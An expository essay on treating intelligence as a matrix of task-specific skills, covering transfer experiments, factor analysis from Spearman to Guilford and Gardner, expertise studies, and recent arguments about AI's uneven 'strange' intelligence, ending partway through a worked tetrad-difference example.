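# Intelligence as a matrix of task-specific skills: the model, its appeal and its problems

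## What the skill matrix is and what it claims

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, notes that in 1986 two dozen prominent psychologists each defined it somewhat differently. One tradition, which Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, treats intelligence as a single general ability used in all of a person's thinking. Another treats it as how efficiently an agent (a person, an animal or a machine that acts) picks up new skills. A simpler view treats it as a table with a score for each agent on each task. On this view, there is nothing more to being intelligent than those scores.

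A skill matrix is a table with one row for each agent, one column for each task, and a performance score in each cell. An agent's row of scores is its profile.

### Tasks, skills and abilities

A task is anything an agent can do well or badly under stated conditions, such as multiplying two-digit numbers without paper. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, show why the conditions matter by comparing a mathematics exam taken with a calculator to the same exam taken without one. The two versions require different mental operations, so they are arguably different tasks. There is no settled rule for counting tasks, so whoever draws up a matrix has to decide what counts as a separate column.

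A skill is what an agent can reliably do at one task. It is a lasting feature of the agent, so a single result is only evidence of it. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, accounts for this by writing the performance of a system π on an exercise μ as R(π, μ) and using its expected value, roughly the average over many attempts. Each cell of the matrix should hold that average.

Knowledge is information the agent already has. For example, Ana knows that she keeps her scissors in the bread bin. A skill may rest on knowledge, practice, quick reasoning or a mixture of these, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

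An ability is broader than a skill and harder to measure. According to Chollet, a test score can be measured directly, while an ability is a construct that psychologists infer from many scores and that supports performance across a range of tasks, including new ones. A standard example is fluid reasoning, which Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe as the ability to solve problems in novel situations where already-acquired skills and knowledge are no help. The line between skill and ability is not sharp, though. Psychologists' tests also cover reading and writing, which people acquire through experience, and Chollet thinks these are really skills with many uses.

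### A small example

Suppose Ana, her visitor Ben, a chess engine and an AI assistant with a camera take five tests, each scored from 0 to 100. All the numbers are fictional.

| | Finding things in Ana's house | Finding things in an unfamiliar house | Mental arithmetic | Chess | Writing a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Ben | 40 | 75 | 65 | 55 | 80 |
| Chess engine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
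| AI assistant with a camera | 30 | 45 | 95 | 60 | 90 |

The cell where Ana's row meets the chess column holds only her chess score, 40. Her whole row is her profile. She is superb in her own house, decent at letters and weak at chess. The column for Ana's house compares the four agents on that one task, and Ana has by far the highest score.

Ben scores 40 in Ana's house and 75 in the other one, although both are unfamiliar to him. To explain the difference, suppose that the other house is new to all four agents and has things in the usual places, while Ana arranges hers according to habits that only she knows.

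Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons along a row. We can say that Ben, with 55 at chess, did better than Ana, with 40, because both took the same test. Whether Ana is better at arithmetic (50) than at chess (40) depends on whether ten points mean the same thing on both tests. Hernández-Orallo notes that if one problem is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate any combined score. Using a common range of 0 to 100 removes that distortion, but does not guarantee that a point means the same thing on every test.

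The chess engine's zeros in the table mean only that it gets nothing done. Barack and Jaegle observe that a rock has no potential to play tennis, which is different from playing it extremely poorly. The same is arguably true of an engine that can't perceive a room, so a blank cell might describe it better than a zero.

No agent in the table dominates another, meaning that none scores at least as high as another on every task and higher on at least one. Ben beats Ana on four of the five tasks but loses badly on the fifth. Ranking them overall would require combining each agent's scores into a composite, and therefore deciding how much each task should count.

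### Correlation

Many arguments about intelligence turn on whether scores on different tasks go together. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r. Take two columns, and for each agent multiply its distance from the average on one task by its distance from the average on the other. Add up the products and rescale the sum so that it must fall between −1 and +1:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

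Here x and y are agent i's scores on the two tasks, and the barred letters are the averages. A value near +1 means agents who do well on one task tend to do well on the other, a value near −1 means they tend to do badly on the other, and a value near 0 means the two scores have no straight-line relation.

The correlation between two tasks depends on which agents are included. Across all four rows of the table, chess and letter-writing correlate at about −0.86. Without the chess engine, they correlate at about +0.96. (With Ana and Ben alone, the correlation would be exactly +1, because any two agents who differ on both tasks give either +1 or −1.) Four rows are far too few for a serious estimate, but correlations in larger samples also depend on who is included. A correlation also doesn't identify its cause. One ability might contribute to both skills, one skill might help the other, or the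 same schooling might have taught both.

### Tables with more than one axis for a single agent

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) arranges a single agent's abilities in a grid, by type of goal and type of environment, because an agent may reach one sort of goal easily in one environment and hardly at all in another. The first two columns of the example are a small case of this, since the goal in both is to find things and only the house changes.

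*OS-MAP* (2025), a test for AI agents that operate a computer, crosses five levels of automation with three scopes of generalisation. The levels track how far the agent can work without human help, and the scopes track how wide a range of demands it can meet. *AgentOmnia* (2026) instead lists ten capabilities separately from the task's subject area and assigns each task one or more of them. A procurement request, for example, may need planning, information gathering and tool use, so a low score on procurement would not show which of these the agent was weak at.

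A grid can also show a pattern that a single figure hides. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) plots the success of entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition between artificial agents, by the size of a reward and its distance from the agent. One entrant, Juohmaru, succeeded 54% of the time and failed mostly where the task was objectively hardest. Another, y-yang, succeeded 70% of the time, but its failures ran in a diagonal band across the grid, a pattern that difficulty alone would not produce. Y-yang is the better agent by total score, but the grid is more useful than the total for predicting how an entrant would do on the next trial.

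An ordinary skill matrix can represent a grid of five levels by three scopes as fifteen columns, with the agent's results as one row. Flattening the grid loses only the information about which cells were next to each other.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "a collection of task-specific skills" comes from Chollet, who uses it for one of two views of intelligence that he argues have long implicitly guided AI research. The other view is that the mind is a blank slate that can learn anything. Chollet calls both "likely incorrect" as accounts of the human mind and instead proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills.

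Chollet finds the skills view in evolutionary psychology and in early AI. Evolutionary psychology holds that much of human thought comes from special-purpose adaptations, each of which arose to solve a problem that our ancestors kept meeting. In early AI, Chollet points especially to Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, who in 1968 defined AI as the science of building machines that can perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by [humans]" (p. v, as quoted by Hernández-Orallo). The definition appeared in *Semantic Information Processing*, a collection of work on early AI programs. According to the Computer History Museum, these included Bertram Raphael's SIR, for understanding natural language, and Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, which solved problems stated in ordinary language.

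Nils Nilsson took a similar view to Minsky's in 1971, when he described the goal of the field as machines that perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence" (quoted in Rapaport, *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*). By 1988 Minsky's own wording was looser. He spoke of things "that people consider to require intelligence" (quoted in Maloof, 2015, *Mark's Fav Definitions of AI*), which makes the list of tasks depend on popular opinion.

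The 1968 definition defines a field of research but leaves intelligence itself undefined, so it commits anyone who accepts it to very little. If a task requires intelligence in a human, then intelligence seems to be something the human brings to the task, beyond getting it done. Someone who believes in one general ability could accept that. Evolutionary psychology makes a claim about how the mind is built, which is a separate question from how engineers should judge a machine. Chollet is probably right that the definition and evolutionary psychology encouraged the same habit of testing one task at a time, but they do not form a single thesis.

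### Three claims

At least three claims travel under the name of the skills view.

The reporting claim is that a skill matrix is a good way to record what agents can do, whatever causes the scores. People who reject the rest of the view can accept this modest claim. A headteacher who believes in general intelligence still sends home a separate mark for each subject. The forum post *disentangling competence and intelligence* defines competence as the ability to achieve goals in an environment and reserves "intelligence" for the means of reaching an understanding that the agent does not yet have. A matrix could record competence in this sense without measuring intelligence. Even Chollet grants that task performance is a perfectly good measure when people only want the system to do the task as specified.

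Vague tasks, unreliable scores, and tests that work differently for a person and a machine all threaten the reporting claim. Barack and Jaegle raise a deeper measurement problem. They imagine a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to find his way around Manhattan. He does much worse without the notebook, and he could not navigate at all in a forest, which has no street grid. They conclude that the skill belongs to the agent together with his surroundings, and that it is a mistake to score the agent alone. This is a problem for a matrix whose rows are labelled only with names. But the labels can include the surroundings ("with notebook, in Manhattan"), and Barack and Jaegle themselves accept comparisons between agents when the context and the task stay fixed. The objection therefore limits what a matrix can show but does not rule it out.

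The separateness claim is that the skills in the matrix are independent and that no general ability lies behind them. This is a claim about how minds work, so it can be tested directly. If people who are good at chess also tend to be good at arithmetic, or if practice at one improves the other, that would be evidence against independence. It would not be evidence against the reporting claim, because scores can be listed in a table even if they are correlated.

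Someone could also accept the separateness claim and reject the other two, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to doing. They doubt that general intelligence is one real thing, and they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that humans come prepared for a number of specific intellectual operations. But they also deny that there is any definitive list of goals and environments, so no set of columns could be the right one. And they define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals *through the use of information*, and no one can confirm from a score alone that an agent succeeded that way.

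According to the identity claim, being intelligent is nothing more than having the skills in the matrix. This is the most ambitious of the claims, and the only one about what intelligence is. One definition in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) comes very close to it: "doing well at a broad range of tasks is an empirical definition of 'intelligence'".

The identity claim does not require skills to be independent. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously*, start from a model called mutualism, in which mental skills help one another to grow and so are far from independent. In this model, the general factor (the single statistical variable that best summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on mental tests) is only an index with no causal role, and the total on an intelligence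 test is a weighted sum of scores with nothing hidden underneath. The identity claim does not require the reporting claim either. Barack and Jaegle, who define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, think that a plain table of agents puts that disposition in the wrong place.

So correlations and bad tests cannot refute the identity claim, but cases in which the scores don't match our judgement of intelligence might. Imagine two players with identical profiles, one of whom reached her level at chess in a month and the other in twenty years. The identity claim implies that they are equally intelligent, which many people will find hard to accept. A defender can say that the matrix was missing a column for learning new games, but this partly concedes that learning was what mattered. Hernández-Orallo suggests that when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the real winner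 was the research team that had built it. Ana's score of 95 in her own house raises the same doubt, because she earned it by living there.

One can reject the identity claim without believing in a hidden quantity that no test can reach. Psychologists have good reason to distrust such a quantity, and Linn (1989) reports a broad consensus among them that "real intelligence", in the sense of a fixed capacity behind performance, is an imaginary entity. He adds that the consensus starts to break down as soon as they try to say what intelligence is instead. Someone who rejects the fixed capacity can still think that the speed of learning, or the way an agent reaches its answers, belongs to intelligence as much as the scores do.

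## The case for separate skills

Researchers have run more experiments on the separateness claim than on either of the other two. Its defenders think that words such as "memory", "attention" and "intelligence" each name a large collection of specific skills that people mistake for a single ability.

### The transfer experiments of 1901

Schools around 1900 often justified their exercises by saying that close, accurate work improves a pupil's attention in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. They looked for what psychologists now call transfer, improvement on one task that results from practice on another. They gave people a set of tasks, trained them on a different task until they had clearly improved, and then retested them on the first set.

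In one of Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, six people guessed the areas of paper shapes in square centimetres. They then practised on rectangles of between 10 and 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after every guess. One person, E. B., finished practice with an average error of 0.4. Without answers to check, E. B.'s error was 4.1 on rectangles of the same shape (down from 9.8 before training) and 7.9 on triangles, circles and irregular figures of similar size (down from 10.5). Much of the skill was therefore specific to rectangles, and a good part of it depended on seeing the answers. Two of the six got worse at the other shapes.

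Thorndike and Woodworth held that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. For example, someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can notice that a circle is about as big. One subject, Be., noticed a habit of guessing too low, and correcting for it helped with every shape. Be.'s error on the unpractised shapes fell from 28.0 to 5.2, by far the largest gain in the group.

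Thorndike and Woodworth also asked how finely skills divide. If judging areas of around 40 square centimetres were a single skill, a person should judge 41 about as well as 42. One subject's typical error was 6.2 at 41 and 3.1 at 42. Each figure rests on only ten guesses, so that gap alone proves little. But they examined six series of guesses for similar jumps, and in four of them they calculated that chance was a very poor explanation. Taken literally, this would mean a skill matrix with separate columns for 41 and 42 square centimetres.

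Experiments on reading gave similar results. Five people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, then were tested on other pairs of letters. On pages like the practice ones, their accuracy improved most with *s* and *p* and with *e* and *r*, which each share a letter with the practised pair. Another subject, W., spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs and cut the time for a set of pages from 617 seconds to 431. On other parts of speech, W.'s time barely fell, from 2,556 seconds to 2,455, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

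Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the mind is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". They thought that the ability to attend could only mean the sum of a person's abilities to attend to particular things. The identity claim is the same view applied to intelligence, that it is only the sum of a person's particular abilities.

The view is appealing partly because claims about specific skills are easy to test. An experimenter can check whether a morning of marking verbs makes W. better at marking adverbs. Checking whether the morning strengthened W.'s "attention" is much harder, because someone who believes it did can always reply that the experimenter chose the wrong test.

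But the experiments don't settle the matter. Thorndike and Woodworth called them rough and warned against taking individual records too seriously. The experiments also measured how well people did the new task, not how fast they would have learned it with practice. Practice with verbs might have left W. no better at adverbs but quicker to improve at them.

The appeal to shared elements is also rather hard to test, because a defender can usually find a common element after seeing that practice carried over, and can say there was none if it didn't. Some elements are also very widely shared. Be.'s habit of correcting for a known bias would help with a great many tasks, and the more such elements there are, the less separate the skills become.

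Even a complete lack of transfer would not show that skills are uncorrelated. Suppose Ana practises arithmetic for a year and her chess does not improve. People who are good at arithmetic might still tend to be good at chess, because some inborn capacity helps with both. Thorndike and Woodworth saw this possibility and answered it with unpublished results from Columbia University and Teachers College, in which scores on different tests had little or no correlation. But later testing found positive correlations almost everywhere.

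### Thurstone, Guilford and Gardner

Training people on every pair of tasks would take far too long. Measuring correlations between tasks is quicker, and from the 1930s the case for separate abilities relied heavily on them.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave 56 tests to 240 students and published the results in *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938). He used factor analysis, a method that looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations among a large number of tests. It treats each score as a weighted sum:

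$$x_{ij} = \lambda_{j1} f_{i1} + \lambda_{j2} f_{i2} + \dots + \lambda_{jm} f_{im} + e_{ij}$$

Here x is person i's score on test j, the f's are that person's levels on m factors, and e is the part of the score the factors don't explain. The λ's, or loadings, measure how strongly the score depends on each factor.

Thurstone decided that he did not need a general factor. He found about seven primary abilities instead: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. These are broad abilities, groups of related skills that lie between single tasks and the general factor, so his model has far fewer parts than Thorndike and Woodworth's.

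Different sets of factors can reproduce the same correlations, so we can't tell from the scores alone which set is right. Suppose a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test correlate at 0.24. One analyst might say that both tests load 0.7 on a general factor, and that vocabulary loads +0.5 and arithmetic −0.5 on a second factor, which contrasts words with numbers. If the factors are uncorrelated, the predicted correlation between the tests is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.24. Another analyst might rotate the same two factors by 45 degrees to get a verbal factor, on which vocabulary loads 0.85 and arithmetic 0.14, and a number factor, on which the loadings are reversed. The predicted correlation is then 2 × 0.85 × 0.14, which is again 0.24.

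Thurstone chose between such solutions by looking for "simple structure", in which each test loads heavily on a few factors and hardly at all on the rest. This preference is reasonable because it makes factors easy to interpret, but it counts against a general factor, on which every test loads.

Thurstone's primary abilities also turned out to be correlated. He came to think that he could get simple structure properly only if he let the factors correlate. In *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (1941), he and Thelma Thurstone tested schoolchildren and found that those who were high on one primary ability tended to be high on the others. A general factor, at a second level above the primary abilities, could account for this. It was probably obscured in 1938 because the students tested were all fairly able, and a narrow range of ability lowers correlations. Thurstone's work is still good evidence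 that there are several broad abilities, but not that they are independent.

J. P. Guilford, another American psychologist, divided the mind much more finely. His "structure of intellect" was a grid that classified every intellectual task by its operation (what the mind does), its content (what kind of material it works on) and its product (what form the result takes). In its first form the grid had five operations, four contents and six products, which makes 120 cells, and Guilford expected a distinct ability in each. Knowing what words mean was one ability, and listing as many white, edible things as possible was another, because it involves producing many ideas instead of recognising one.

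Researchers used the grid to work out which abilities to look for, much as chemists once used gaps in the periodic table to work out which elements were missing. Guilford and his colleagues wrote tests for the empty cells and reported finding most of the abilities they had predicted.

Guilford and his colleagues, however, used a method that was almost certain to find the abilities they proposed. They specified in advance which tests should load on which factor, then rotated the factors to match that pattern as closely as possible. Horn and Knapp (1973), in *On the Subjective Character of the Empirical Base of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect Model*, applied the same method to randomly generated hypotheses, which fitted about as well as Guilford's. The apparent confirmations were therefore very weak evidence for the 120 abilities, though this doesn't show that the abilities don't exist. Guilford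 disputed the criticism, but by the 1980s he too allowed the abilities to correlate and to form larger groups.

Howard Gardner's *Frames of Mind* (1983) relied much less on test scores. Gardner asked, for example, whether brain damage can destroy an ability while sparing others, whether some prodigies excel at it alone, and whether it has a plausible evolutionary history. He arrived at seven intelligences, which Pavese lists in *Intelligence Socialism* as linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic, intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and interpersonal (understanding others). Gardner later added an eighth, for recognising and classifying things in nature.

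If a stroke takes away someone's speech but leaves her drawing intact, then speech and drawing must depend on at least partly different brain mechanisms. But skills with different mechanisms can still be correlated, just as people with fit hearts tend to have fit lungs even though the heart and lungs are different organs.

Gardner also claimed that the intelligences are only weakly correlated, but this did badly when psychologists tested it. In *Beyond g* (2006), Visser, Ashton and Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all drew substantially on one general factor, while the bodily, musical and intrapersonal tests generally drew on it less. Gardner replied that the tests were poor measures of his intelligences because many relied on language and logic even when they were meant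 to measure something else. He may be partly right, but without better tests, his claim of weak correlations has little support.

### A trained memory and a day at the races

The most vivid evidence that skills are separate comes from two studies of experts. The first concerns digit span, the number of random digits a person can repeat in order after hearing them once. Most people manage about seven. Psychologists have often treated this limit as a basic fact about human memory, and some have linked it to intelligence test scores.

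Ericsson, Chase and Faloon's *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reported that one student raised his memory span from 7 digits to 79 with more than 230 hours of practice. Chase and Ericsson explain how he did it in *Skilled Memory* (1980). The student, whom they call SF, had an average memory and average intelligence for a college student. An experimenter read him digits at one per second. The next list was one digit longer if he repeated them all correctly and one digit shorter if he didn't.

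On the fourth day SF explained that he had reached his limit. The next day his span jumped by four standard deviations, and he mentioned for the first time that he was using a trick. He was a good long-distance runner, and he had begun to hear the digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some digits don't make a possible time, so he added other rules, such as remembering 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6. After about six months he could code 95% of the digits in ways like these. He also learned to organise the groups so that he could recall them in order. After two years his span was about 80, four times the highest that Chase and Ericsson could find in the literature.

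SF's digit span rose more than tenfold, but his span for random consonants was still about seven. Shared elements would explain this very well, because he

memorized digits as running times and couldn't do the same with consonants such as *K, R, B*. It would also be hard to say that SF had improved his "memory" in general when only one of these two skills had improved.

People don't seem to need to be runners to learn the skill, either. In a later study, *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, researchers taught two more people with average digit spans to turn digits into historical dates or nouns, and trained them on strings of 80 to 90 digits.

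Someone who believes in a general capacity could reasonably reply that SF used long-term memory to get around the limit of his short-term memory, without raising that limit. Chase and Ericsson describe it this way too. Before the training, his digit span was a fair measure of how much he could hold in mind at once, but afterwards it measured his knowledge of running times and his practice at using them. So the study shows that training can change what a score means, and a general ability could still lie behind the scores of people who haven't trained. It is also unclear why SF thought of running times. Chase and Ericsson compare him with an unmotivated subject who did about as well for the first four days, never found a trick and quit after a couple of weeks. The two may have differed in motivation, luck or something closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

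In the other study, conducted at a racetrack and reported in *A Day at the Races* (1986), Ceci and Liker tested 30 men who had been going to the races regularly for years. They classed 14 of the men as experts because these men could use the published facts about the horses to predict which would start with the best odds. The other 16 could not do this nearly as well. Each man then judged ten real races and fifty invented ones, in which Ceci and Liker varied the facts about a horse to see which facts changed his judgement.

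The experts weighed each fact about a horse in light of several others, rather than simply adding up its good points. A slow time, for instance, might count for less if the horse had run a difficult race. Yet the experts and non-experts had almost the same average IQ, about 100, and individual IQs ranged from the low 80s to the high 120s. Among the experts, IQ had almost no relation to how complex a man's reasoning was, and experts with low IQs reasoned in more complex ways than non-experts with high IQs.

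Detterman and Spry (1988) criticized the study's methods in *Is It Smart to Play the Horses?* and argued that the study could not support so strong a conclusion. Ceci and Liker defended their measures and their result the same year in *Stalking the IQ-Expertise Relation*.

The critics have the stronger argument on sample size. Hunt (2011), in *What Use Is Intelligence?*, uses the racetrack study as an example of research that is too small to detect anything but large relationships. If 30 men show no correlation between IQ and skill, the true correlation could still be anywhere from about −0.36 to +0.36, with 95% confidence. For the 14 experts alone, the range is about −0.53 to +0.53.

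The choice of men also matters. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* discusses a common complaint that studies of experts leave out most of the population and so hide any effect of ability. Ceci and Liker partly avoided this by including non-experts, but all their subjects were devoted racegoers. *Research links IQ and betting on horse racing* (2022) describes a study of more than 15,000 Finnish men in which those with higher IQs were more likely to bet on horses. If that is also true of Americans, a man with an IQ of 85 who has spent years at the track is unusual. He may have stayed because he was exceptionally talented or exceptionally keen, and a sample full of such men would make IQ look less useful than it is.

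Even so, a man can score poorly on an IQ test and still reason in a very complex way about something he knows well. This counts against the idea that an IQ score sets a ceiling on how well a person can think. It does little to undermine the idea of a general factor, which explains only part of the variation in skill and so leaves plenty of room for exceptions. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain General Models of Expertise*, find the research on experts hard to interpret for these reasons, but say that research on job performance provides a wealth of consistent evidence that cognitive ability matters in practice.

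Ceci's later work also suggests that such skills are local. In *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn report that people do not apply this kind of everyday expertise to an unfamiliar problem until someone shows them how it resembles a familiar one. The common elements that Thorndike and Woodworth described may therefore be of little use to a person who hasn't noticed them.

### Recent statements of the view

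If picking horses takes such complicated reasoning, it seems strange to deny that it is a form of intelligence. Pavese thinks the same about bodily skills. She uses "elitism" for the usual view that theoretical and intellectual skills, such as mathematics and chess, have a special connection to intelligence that carpentry and football lack. She defends "socialism", the view that there is no such divide. If we judge intelligence by what people do, she argues, all skilful behaviour counts as intelligent just because it is skilful. She adds that similar effects usually have similar causes, so the mental processes behind mathematics and carpentry probably do not differ much in kind either.

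Pavese finds elitism in ordinary speech, where people readily infer that a maths genius is a genius but hesitate to infer the same of a soccer genius. She also finds it in psychologists' response to Gardner, since many dismissed his bodily intelligence as mere aptitude or motor skill. This makes Visser, Ashton and Vernon's results harder to interpret. Bodily skills were among those less closely related to the general factor. If psychologists exclude such skills because they are not "really" intelligence, it is less surprising that the remaining ones correlate.

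Her view adds columns to the matrix for gymnastics and embroidery, but it leaves open whether the columns correlate, so it still isn't the claim that the skills are separate. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whom Pavese counts as a fellow socialist, went further. He thought there are as many kinds of intelligence as spheres of human activity, and that the general question "What is intelligence?" hardly makes sense.

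The technology writer Kevin Kelly presented a popular version of the view in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his site The Technium. Kelly asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. He says nobody has evidence for any such ranking and each animal has its own strengths. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. He concludes that minds do not fall on a single scale of intelligence. He then makes the further, more doubtful claim that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

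The evidence from animals is less conclusive than it seems. Kelly admits that animals might share some general intelligence that nobody has found a way to measure, and the lack of a measure doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. He also argues from engineering that no design can be best at everything, because improving one feature means giving up some of another. That is true when resources are fixed, but when they aren't, a new laptop can be faster, lighter and longer-lasting than an old one. Kelly also doesn't fully hold that skills are separate, since he describes the parts of a mind as dependent on one another.

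Another attraction of the view is that it avoids "false reification", the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. A comment on the essay in The New Atlantis praises Kelly for this. Stephen Jay Gould had accused intelligence testers of the mistake in *The Mismeasure of Man*. A school can average a pupil's marks in French, music and physics, but the average is not a quantity inside the pupil that causes the marks. A skill matrix avoids the temptation to treat a summary score as such a quantity, because it contains no summary score. The comment concedes that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others, but denies that this matters. It does matter to the claim that the skills are separate, even if correlations alone don't prove that a general ability exists as a thing in the head.

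Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the most careful recent defence. They argue against what they call the linear model, on which we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less intelligent to more. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, which makes it relative to the goal and the environment. A self-driving car can't make a legal move at chess, and a chess program can't find its way to city hall. Humans depend on the right environment too, and almost all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. Since there are very many kinds of goal and environment, there are very many respects in which one agent can be more intelligent than another.

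To combine skills in different tasks into a single scale, someone would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each should count, test the agents and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a Model X that does this and gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56. They say there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different score. Apes presumably have some general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and if they chose the tasks, they probably wouldn't include spelling.

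A real, measurable ability behind performance on all the tasks would solve the problem, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. Their best example is eyesight. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it is not at all obvious that this belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of general intelligence excludes a large part of what human minds do, while including it, they think, groups together abilities that are not naturally related.

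They distinguish "familiar" from "strange" intelligence. An intelligence is more familiar the more it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. They expect artificial intelligence to be strange, combining superhuman performance at some tasks with errors that few people would make.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image-recognition programs. Researchers can make a program mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that no human would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the programs understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle as a blind spot, like those that optical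 illusions reveal in people, whereas the linear model would place the system far below us. By the same reasoning, they hold that we can infer little about the rest of an AI system's profile from a high score on an IQ test.

The skills view is most attractive as an explanation of uneven abilities. We should expect them if skills are separate, whereas they are puzzling if one general ability is supposed to lift every score. But the explanation is rather weak, because it would fit almost any uneven profile and we can't use it to predict which tasks a system will fail.

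Chilson and Schwitzgebel take from Gardner the idea that people come prepared for specific operations and the claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans. He is a weak authority on the correlations, given what Visser, Ashton and Vernon found. However, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition of intelligence does not depend on him, and neither does their point that there is no definitive list of goals. Their claim that a single scale throws away a huge amount of information does not assume that the correlations are weak, since they make it only "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak".

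The condition matters more than they suggest. If people who do well on Model X's tasks also tend to do well on Model Y's, the two models will rank people in much the same order, and the choice between them won't matter much. So their argument is weaker than it looks when applied to adult humans taking mental tests. It is much stronger when the agents are of very different kinds, because a correlation found among humans need not hold for an octopus or a computer program. In the small table of Ana, Ben and the two machines, the chess engine alone reversed a correlation.

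## The case for one general ability

People's scores on different mental tests are nearly always positively correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also be better than average at arithmetic, at remembering lists and at finding the rule behind a pattern. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. If skills were as separate as Thorndike and Woodworth thought, most of these correlations should be close to zero. The positive correlations are the main reason for believing in a general ability.

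### Spearman's schoolboys

Spearman reported the pattern in 1904, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. His best data came from a boys' preparatory school. He took the boys' examination ranks in four branches of study and adjusted them for age. One branch, "English", covered all the lessons taught in English, including history, geography and scripture. He added a ranking for musical ability and a test of how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear.

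| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they average about 0.61. The ability to hear small differences in pitch correlated more strongly with skill in Classics (0.66) than with skill in music (0.40). Spearman was especially struck by the order of the correlations, which almost always shrink along each row and down each column. A single common ability would explain this pattern if Classics depended on it heavily and music much less.

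He also corrected for errors of measurement. An unreliable test lowers a correlation, because the errors on one test have nothing to do with the errors on the other. Spearman therefore divided the observed correlation by a measure of how well each test agreed with itself:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, since both often missed. But the man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives about 1, which is correct because both were aiming at the same bands.

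At the school, the formula gave a correlation of about 1 between whatever pitch and music had in common and whatever the four branches of study had in common. Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

This was far too much to conclude from 33 boys at one small school, and the pitch figures in the table come from only the 22 who took music lessons. The correction also magnifies chance errors. One of Spearman's corrected figures was 1.04, which is impossible for a correlation, and he averaged it with another estimate of 0.96 to get 1. Still, the positive correlations themselves have held up extremely well.

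### The factor model

Spearman's explanation became the first factor model. In its simplest form each score has two parts:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + s_{ij}$$

This is Thurstone's equation with a single general factor, g, instead of several. λ is again the test's loading, and s is everything specific to the test, including luck. All the variables have an average of 0, and x and g have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with each other.

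Two tests can then correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number series, 0.6 for rotating shapes in the mind and 0.5 for remembering a list of words. The model gives these six correlations:

| | Number series (0.7) | Rotating shapes (0.6) | Word list (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
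| Number series (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Rotating shapes (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

A psychologist who has the correlations but not the loadings can test the model with a tetrad difference. This means taking four tests, pairing them off in two different ways, multiplying the correlations within each pairing, and subtracting:

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} - r_{13}\,r_{24} = 0.56 \times 0.30 - 0.48 \times 0.35 = 0.168 - 0.168 = 0$$

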